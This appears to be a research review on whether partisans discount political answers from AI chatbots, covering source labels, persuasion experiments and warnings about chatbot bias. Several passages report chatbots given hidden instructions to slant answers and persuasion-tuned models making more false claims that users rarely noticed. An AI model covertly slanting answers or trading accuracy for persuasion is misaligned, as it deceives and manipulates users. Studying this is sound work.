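Republicans now think better of AI than Democrats do, and the partisan gap in views of AI companies is recent. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). In the same polling, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Harris Poll, which ran the surveys, says technology companies had stronger reputations among Democrats in the last decade. It attributes the reversal partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth, and partly to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI.

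Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Each company's score comes from about 325 people, at most around 160 from each party, so a 1-point gap could easily arise by chance, though a 12-point gap would be less likely to.

A Republican may therefore think well of OpenAI and still find ChatGPT's answers liberal. Democrats should now discount ChatGPT's answer about tax cuts more than he does if reputation determines how much weight people give it, but less than he does if perceived slant does. The Harris scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they measure six dimensions of company reputation and not which party people think a chatbot favours.

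Opinion of AI in general also changes quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favourable than average in October.

People trust AI more to be accurate than to be unbiased. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions. Trust also varies by product. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost net trust in the United States over the past year. xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained 6.

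## Whether people weigh a claim differently because a machine made it

A Republican who doubts ChatGPT's answer about tax cuts may think ChatGPT is liberal, or he may distrust any machine's answer on the subject. Psychologists call the second attitude *algorithm aversion*, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. The opposite, giving it more weight, is *algorithm appreciation*. People who show appreciation may be relying on the *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are objective, systematic and accurate and have no personal motives.

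Attitudes toward machines in general differ from perceived partisanship, which concerns one system or its maker. A Republican can trust his car's navigation and have a better opinion of AI than most Democrats do, yet believe that OpenAI built ChatGPT to favour the left. His general trust in machines and his belief about ChatGPT lead to different predictions about how he will treat its answers.

| What the user believes | Answer that suits Democrats | Answer that suits Republicans |
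|---|---|---|
| Machines give worse advice than people | Less weight | Less weight |
| Machines are more objective than people | More weight | More weight |
| This chatbot favours Democrats | Less weight | Full weight, or more |

An experiment that shows Republicans only answers that suit Democrats can't distinguish the first belief from the third. The two kinds of trust can also change by different amounts. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a strong warning about a chatbot's bias made people rate it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10.

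### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five experiments. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model built from the same data made the same forecasts. Participants then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some had seen the model's forecasts next to the right answers, some had seen their own results, some both, and some neither.

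People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both their own and the model's forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results, which had larger errors, rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 among those who had seen no results, a difference that could be due to chance.

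People seem to forgive themselves for mistakes that they hold against a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. They measured how far each person moved:

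weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was then advised 163 would change the guess to 174, moving 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice. In the terms of the first section, the human label attenuated the advice by about 33% relative to the algorithm label.

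The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs, giving algorithmic advice a weight of 0.37 and human advice 0.21, and when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers who study judgement to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

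Whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake explains much of the apparent conflict between these two sets of experiments. Participants in the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments never had. Logg and colleagues point out that most participants in the control groups of *Algorithm Aversion*, who hadn't seen the model make a mistake either, also chose the model. They add that later writers often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, though the paper does not claim this.

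People's preference for an algorithm's advice also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. It was weaker, too, among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, who took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

Some people don't have a strong preference between a human and an algorithm until they know more. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between the two in a range of settings split about evenly. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

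### How far this applies to politics

Most of these experiments asked questions that had a right answer and gave participants no reason to prefer one answer over another, such as how much a man in a photograph weighs. But a Republican asked about tax cuts cares which answer is true, and the question is partly about values.

People may accept a machine's calculation but not its moral judgement. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred human fund managers to algorithms for investments with moral undertones, though they stress that people vary widely in their tolerance of algorithms. If this carries over to politics, a Republican should be more willing to accept a chatbot's figure for the revenue lost to a tax cut than its view on whether the cut was fair.

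Several features of political chatbot use should make people averse to a machine's advice. Users usually compare the answer with their own opinion, and many have caught a chatbot in an error. Those who follow politics closely may also see themselves as experts, as the national security professionals did. But people who ask chatbots about elections mostly want facts, and they may well think a machine is better informed about those.

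People also may not think of a chatbot as an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked participants to define "algorithm", the most common answers involved mathematics, equations or calculations. Chatbots converse in prose and sometimes make things up. People who associate algorithms with arithmetic could trust a forecasting formula but not a chatbot, so experiments with AI-written text provide better evidence.

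### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read an argument of about 100 words on one of four policies: geoengineering, importing medicines, salaries for college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for users' posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which were then corrected for factual errors. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that an "expert AI model" had generated the argument, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. They rated their agreement with the argument's position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

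On average, the arguments moved them by 9.74 points. Gallegos and colleagues give these figures for each label:

| Label | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 |
| No label | 9.35 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, although 94.6% of people in the AI group believed that an AI was the author. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

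The comparison between the AI label and no label has a margin of error of just under 2 points either way, so the label could have cut persuasion by as much as 1.7 points (about 18%) or increased it slightly. This rules out anything like the 71% gap that Hovland and Weiss found between trusted and distrusted sources.

Gallegos and colleagues also found that political party made no significant difference to the labels' effect, but this result is much less certain. Only about 320 people, 20% of the sample, were Republicans, with just over 100 for each label. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the AI label's effect among Republicans is about 4 points either way, nearly half the whole persuasive effect. The researchers also chose issues that were little discussed and not polarized, such as athletes' pay, to make persuasion more likely. Republicans therefore had few reasons to suspect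 AI of misleading them with a liberal bias.

Both labels described the author as an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for plainer or more sceptical labels. In another experiment, on health, finance and politics, people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than the same arguments labelled as human-written. But a person's rating of an argument does not reliably show whether it changed their mind, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after.

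### Labels on a conversation partner

A source label might matter more in a conversation, where the source is harder to forget than when it is named in a line above a paragraph. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. Each person then had a two-round exchange with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the belief with facts. Half were told they were talking to an AI and half that they were talking to an expert. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

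Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues report that the data favoured a model without the label, the style and all their interactions over a model with all of them by more than 500,000 to 1. This shows that these factors together explain little, but the label alone could still have a small effect.

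The "expert" label did not state that the expert was human. In their final comments, 45% of people in that group clearly described a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Natasha Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, and had those in the treatment groups talk with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. These participants believed they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. All three versions reduced participants' certainty in their beliefs, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. The "expert" reduced certainty significantly more than the "fellow respondent", but the difference between "ChatGPT" and the "fellow respondent" was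 not significant.

This result counts against the idea that people find a machine especially convincing, since ChatGPT's name gave no clear advantage over a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. It does not establish that people trust ChatGPT less than an expert. The expert label can have a statistically significant advantage over the fellow respondent while the ChatGPT label narrowly misses significance, even if the effects of the two labels barely differ.

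Goel and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT was more persuasive to people who saw AI as objective or knowledgeable, and found no such pattern. They measured these perceptions rather than randomizing them, so other differences between people could hide a real effect of perceived neutrality. To test for that effect, an experiment would have to vary how neutral the chatbot seems, for instance by telling a randomly chosen group that independent raters from both parties had found it fair.

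The conversations worked on false beliefs common among Democrats and on most of those common among Republicans. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, names two exceptions, the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Both false beliefs involve distrust of scientific institutions, but Goel does not report whether the label mattered more on these topics.

In a later experiment on COVID-19, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a clear penalty for the AI label. They recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative views of the vaccine. The 554 people in the final sample discussed either a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed or an unrelated topic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew their partner was an AI. Others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a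 trainee social worker, and the researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes to support the deception.

Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human one. Measured against the group that discussed something else, the effect was 43% smaller with the AI label than with the human label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse, thinking people would feel less judged by a machine and see it as neutral. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to decide.

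Part of the gap may come from the deception. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group, and had no matching reason to remove anyone from the AI group. If those 87 had moved by about 7 points, as the AI group did, the human-label group would have averaged about 11 points, and the gap would have been about 4. If they hadn't moved at all, the gap would have been less than 2 points. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade.

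Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. Health may matter more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and people may have become more wary of chatbots by the later experiment. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The ratings of neutrality are also ambiguous, because participants gave them after the AI had argued against something they believed. Some may have changed their minds less because they thought the AI was biased, and others may have called it biased because it disagreed with them.

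Labelling a partner as human can make a political conversation more engaging, even when no AI is involved. Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Not?*, had 126 people chat for half an hour with trained research staff and told some participants that their partner was a bot. Those who thought they were talking to a person reported a warmer relationship and more interest in politics. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people can see a machine as fair and still prefer to talk to a human.

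### Less bias, but also less trust

The best evidence for the machine heuristic comes from studies of news. *AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) describes two experiments, with 235 and 279 US adults, that tested whether partisans are less likely to see a story as biased against their side when it is attributed to an AI journalist. The results supported the researchers' earlier finding that they are, because the AI byline prompts people to think of machines as objective. In that earlier experiment, perceived bias fell most among people with the most extreme views on the issue. Ballot and colleagues cite other studies with similar results, including evidence that Republicans rate news and fact-checks credited to AI as less biased than those credited to humans.

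In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people considered AI journalists less biased than human ones but trusted them less. A reader may accept that a machine has no party and still doubt that it understands a Senate race or checks its facts. The two judgements could cancel out, which would explain why AI labels often don't change opinions. In a preregistered experiment with 2,011 Americans, people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the opposing political side.

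An AI label seems most likely to help with partisans when it is attached to a fact-check. For *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed. Invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and some posts carried a fact-check attributed to an AI, to independent fact-checkers or to other users, in the style of Community Notes. Hegemann recorded whether participants reacted to each post, reposted it or commented on it.

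On average, the labels lowered engagement by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%, a relative reduction of about 3%. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most. Notes from other users reduced it only in some analyses, and labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

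The study measured engagement, but a person may stop sharing a claim without believing it less, and a commenter may be criticizing the post. Hegemann included only Republicans, so Democrats might respond to AI labels in the same way. An experiment published in 2020 found that AI fact-checks made Republicans *more* likely to share false information. Hegemann thinks familiarity with AI may have changed their response since then, in which case it could change again.

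### The direction of the AI cue

On this evidence, "AI" alone is a weak cue, and its direction depends on what people compare it with.

| Experiment | The AI label compared with | Result for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | Almost identical |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | 1 point less persuasive, not significant |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | No significant difference |
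| Goel and colleagues | Fellow respondent | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | 6 points less persuasive |
| Hegemann | Independent fact-checkers | More effective among Republicans |

The AI label did worst against people whom participants had little reason to distrust, and best against fact-checkers, whom many Republicans think are biased. People may be more likely to prefer a machine that seems neutral when they see the human alternative as hostile than when they see it as fair. Six comparisons with different topics, outcomes and dates can't prove this explanation, but it fits the results better than a general aversion to AI or a general appreciation of it.

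In the tax example, a plain AI label would take no more than about 2 points off the Republican's 10-point movement if the upper limit in the Gallegos experiment applied, and about 4 if the attenuation in the Ballot experiment did. His suspicion that this chatbot is liberal could reduce the movement further. It could also remove any benefit of the doubt he gives to machines, since the machine heuristic is the assumption that they don't take sides.

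Lowering people's general trust in AI may do little to reduce the influence of a particular AI-written article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article affected readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or a machine had written it. Warning readers beforehand that AI-generated information is unreliable lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

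## How far AI arguments move people across party lines

Labeling an argument as AI-generated usually makes it only slightly less persuasive. To judge how much partisans discount a chatbot, researchers also need to know how much it changes people's views when nothing ties it to a party, and whether it changes them less when it argues for the other side.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults on 707 political issues. The researchers told each of 19 AI models which side of an issue to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of the models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no conversation. Participants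 who initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. They moved people 10.60 points when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, and 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's own moral values and *deep canvassing* (listening and exchanging personal stories), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model details about the participant, such as their starting opinion or party, added less than half a point. A chatbot may therefore be able to persuade Republicans without tailoring its arguments to them.

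Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The researchers checked an AI model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, then had it rate 466,769 claims, of which it rated 81% as accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at first, but almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article, that David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects a chatbot pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

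Newer models persuade more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in text conversations about ten UK policies. Most of the humans were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had done an average of eight hours of paid research. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted people's views, compared with a non-political chat.

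| Persuader | Movement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

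Among people who opposed the assigned position at the start, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some people would have changed sides anyway, so the 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders is a safer figure than the 48%. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

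Participants rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This gives some support to a Republican who discounts everything a one-sided chatbot tells him. Discounting only the false claims would be better, but he probably can't identify them.

### Talking to a chatbot that backs the other candidate

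Partisans had less to defend on most of the 707 issues than they do with a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

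Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. People who talked with a chatbot backing their own candidate moved very little, and many of them had little room to move, since someone who already rates Harris at 95 can only go up by 5. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue of *Nature*.

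Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). The chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points in both countries.

The American figures don't show that Republicans are more open to the other side than Democrats are, because the two groups heard different arguments for different candidates, and one chatbot may have had a better case. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

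### Slant that users are not told about

Lin's participants could see which side the chatbot was on. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats access to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral.

In one task, participants used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot became more favourable to the conservative topic than Democrats who talked with the neutral chatbot. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot became less favourable to that topic.

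In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their plan after consulting the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

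Just over half of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them. The test was weak because it compared groups of about 50 people within each party, and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. When researchers tell a random half of users about a chatbot's aims, the chatbot does persuade those users less, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports. The next section covers warnings about party bias.

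Fisher and colleagues wrote the slant into their chatbots. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues studied whether the lean that commercial models already have is too mild to matter. They first had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. On the survey questions, every model they scored came out on the Democratic side overall, but the lean varied by topic, so for each topic they could pick some models that leaned conservative relative to the others and some that leaned liberal.

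In the experiment that followed, 1,523 Americans (610 Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents) each considered one proposal on gun control, one on immigration, one on policing and one on taxes. For each proposal, a random draw decided whether they would first talk with a model for three minutes and, if so, which kind. They then chose "support" or "oppose". Participants never learned which model they had or its political leaning.

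The table gives the odds of choosing the conservative answer, relative to people who talked with a neutral model or none. A ratio above 1 means the conservative answer became more common.

| Model | Instruction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | Argue the conservative side | 2.16 |
| Liberal-leaning | Argue the liberal side | 0.65 |
| Conservative-leaning | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.97 |
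| Liberal-leaning | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.99 |

Only the instruction to argue made a detectable difference. It made people 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on the model's side than a natural conversation did. In the raw data, 60% of steered conversations ended with the participant on the model's side, compared with 50% of natural ones. Because the researchers chose each model's side at random, a model with no influence would reach roughly 50%.

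Averaged over both kinds of conversation, people moved 3.5 points toward the model's side. The effect was about zero in natural conversations and more than 10 points in the other kind, so the average doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary chat with an AI. It also depends on how many people were in each group. The researchers deliberately put more people in the natural group to make the test of unsteered models as sensitive as possible.

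Aldahoul and colleagues decided in advance on the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, and the results for natural conversations ruled out an effect that large. They stopped recruiting at about 1,500 people, short of the planned maximum of 2,000, because more data had almost no chance of changing that result. Three minutes is a short time, though, and in 391 of the conversations the participant typed nothing before the timer ran out. Excluding those conversations barely changed the estimates. The experiment also didn't test what happens when someone consults the same model every week for years.

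This is fairly reassuring for the Republican with a question about tax cuts. Even if ChatGPT has the lean he suspects, it may do little to change his opinions in one short exchange, as long as nobody has instructed the model to persuade him.

### Whether partisans resist the other side's case

The experiments seem to disagree about whether people move less when a chatbot argues against their party. In Hackenburg's study, people who initially opposed the chatbot's position moved further than the average participant, and Lin's chatbots had a larger effect on opponents than on supporters. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that people were 6.1 points less likely to follow a model that argued against their own party than one that argued for it.

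The way they recorded opinions may explain part of this. Suppose a Republican's support for a tax rise goes from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale and an independent's goes from 45 to 60. Both have moved 15 points, but a yes-or-no question would record only the independent's change, from "oppose" to "support". Committed partisans are the most likely to start far from the middle, so this kind of question can miss more of their movement.

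"Opponent" also means different things in these studies. In Hackenburg's experiments, it means someone who disagreed with a particular statement, perhaps mildly and for reasons unrelated to party. Aldahoul and colleagues sorted people by party, so a Republican who already favoured stricter gun laws counted as an out-partisan when a model argued for such laws.

The party result is shaky, and Aldahoul and colleagues call it a reversal that needs replicating. They had predicted that both groups would move about equally, and their pilot had pointed in the opposite direction. After correction for multiple tests, the gap was statistically significant only when they combined steered and natural conversations. They also asked for opinions only after the conversation, so they relied on statistical adjustment to separate resistance to the model from views that partisans already held.

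People may discount the other side's arguments when they come from a chatbot with no party label, but this is unproven. Hackenburg's and Lin's results do rule out a general refusal to listen, at least among people who agree to take part in such studies.

### Campaign videos and forced attention

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with the kind of material campaigns and advocates already use. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he wanted undocumented immigrants to pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points straight away, and five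 weeks later the effect had shrunk to about 5 points.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude was no better than the advertisements at raising the share of supporters, and it moved people slightly less on a five-point agreement scale.

That tie probably no longer holds. Chen and colleagues based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers, telling it to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. This approach resembles deep canvassing, which did worse than a plain instruction in the *Levers* experiments. With fact-heavy instructions, 2026 models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, but those experiments didn't include campaign videos, so they didn't directly replicate Chen and colleagues' study.

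The paper's more lasting contribution is its distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance. Participants had to stay on the page and knew they should pay attention, whereas a voter at home can skip the advertisement or close the chat. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if the same video ran as an unskippable advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

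Reaching people with chatbots is harder, because people have to choose to talk to them. Researchers advertised a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

They estimated from these trials that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that advertisements keep 1% of their survey effect in real life and that chatbots keep all of it. If both kept 14%, the costs would be about $7 for advertisements and $340 to $530 for chatbots. The real costs could fall between these estimates, since someone who accepts an invitation to chat may be as attentive as a paid participant.

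Forced attention matters especially for partisans. A Republican in a survey can't walk away when a chatbot starts to praise Harris, so the experiment measures how much he discounts the argument after hearing it, but not whether he would have chosen to listen. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in real campaigns hear competing messages. A Trump supporter who moves 4 points after a conversation might hear his own side's rebuttal the same evening.

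Some differences between experiments and everyday use could make real effects larger. People who bring their own question to a chatbot may care more about the answer than someone paid to discuss a randomly assigned topic, and daily use could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the second possibility but could not test it. The effects measured in surveys also seem to be more than politeness toward the researchers, because some of the movement was still detectable months later.

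### Facts, policies and votes

The size of the movement depends partly on what the chatbot is trying to change.

| What the AI tried to change | Movement soon after the conversation |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Boissin and colleagues) | About 10 points |
| Other beliefs that most experts reject (Boissin and colleagues) | About 5 points |
| UK policy attitudes, 2025 models | 9.4 points |
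| UK policy attitudes, newer models | 13.9 points |
| Opponents' view of a candidate, Canada and Poland | About 10 points |
| Trump voters' view of the candidates, US 2024 | 3.9 points |
| Harris voters' view of the candidates, US 2024 | 1.5 points |

The rows come from different countries, models and lengths of conversation, so small differences between them mean little. The rows don't show that facts are easier to change than policy attitudes, although Wood and Porter's work on corrections would suggest they are. But a correction gives people a single fact, whereas the chatbots spent several minutes giving many facts that all supported one policy.

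Opinions of American presidential candidates are the hardest to move. Canadian and Polish voters also have party loyalties, yet they moved further than Americans did. Americans were more persuadable on other questions. When Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than 10 points, and Chen's participants moved by a similar amount on immigration. The most likely explanation is that by late 2024 most Americans had settled opinions of Trump, and a vote for president had become a declaration of which side they were on.

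Changing a vote is harder than changing a rating. A Republican who raises their rating of Harris from 10 to 14 and leaves Trump at 85 has moved as far as the average Trump voter in the experiment, and will vote as before. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbots warmed people toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that chatbots can also warm feelings toward the other party when nobody is campaigning.

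Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a different voting intention after talking with a chatbot, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot figures come from answers given minutes after a compulsory conversation, while the advertising figure comes from votes in real elections, and some of the reported changes are probably noise.

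A chatbot's effect on people's attitudes may also be a poor guide to its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots could get people to take real steps such as signing petitions. But the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions are less effective at getting people to act.

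On this evidence, party loyalty limits a chatbot's influence least on questions where the parties have not told their supporters what to think, and most on the choice of president. On factual questions, the limit can be weak or strong. Most false beliefs in Goel's experiments weakened, but those about climate change and COVID-19 vaccines, which many Republicans connect with their politics, did not. The limit is probably moderate for the Republican's belief about tax revenue, a factual question that his party has argued about for decades.

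## What happens when the AI is presented as partisan

Unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments, the Republican in the tax example already believes that the chatbot is liberal. Four recent papers come close to his situation. In them, researchers told people that ChatGPT favoured the other party, warned them that an AI may be trying to persuade them, revealed which company's chatbot had checked a claim, or built fact-checking chatbots that leaned left and right.

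### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison ran the most direct test, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject: tax cuts pay for themselves, the government should cut spending in hard times as a household does, rent control improves affordable housing, each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs, and buying American makes the country wealthier.

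For each claim, participants chose between the misconception and a statement of the economists' view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. About 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade people of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

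Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The *neutral notice* mentioned no party. People read that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies work to reduce bias, and that they should treat the answers as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- The *light warning* linked ChatGPT to the other party. Republicans read that its training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, which could bias its answers. Democrats read the same about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
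- The *heavy warning* added facts about Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump at the White House.

| Group | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Attenuation |
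|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.20 | – |
| Neutral notice | About 1.2 | About 2%, not significant |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The attenuation formula from the first section gives the last figure:

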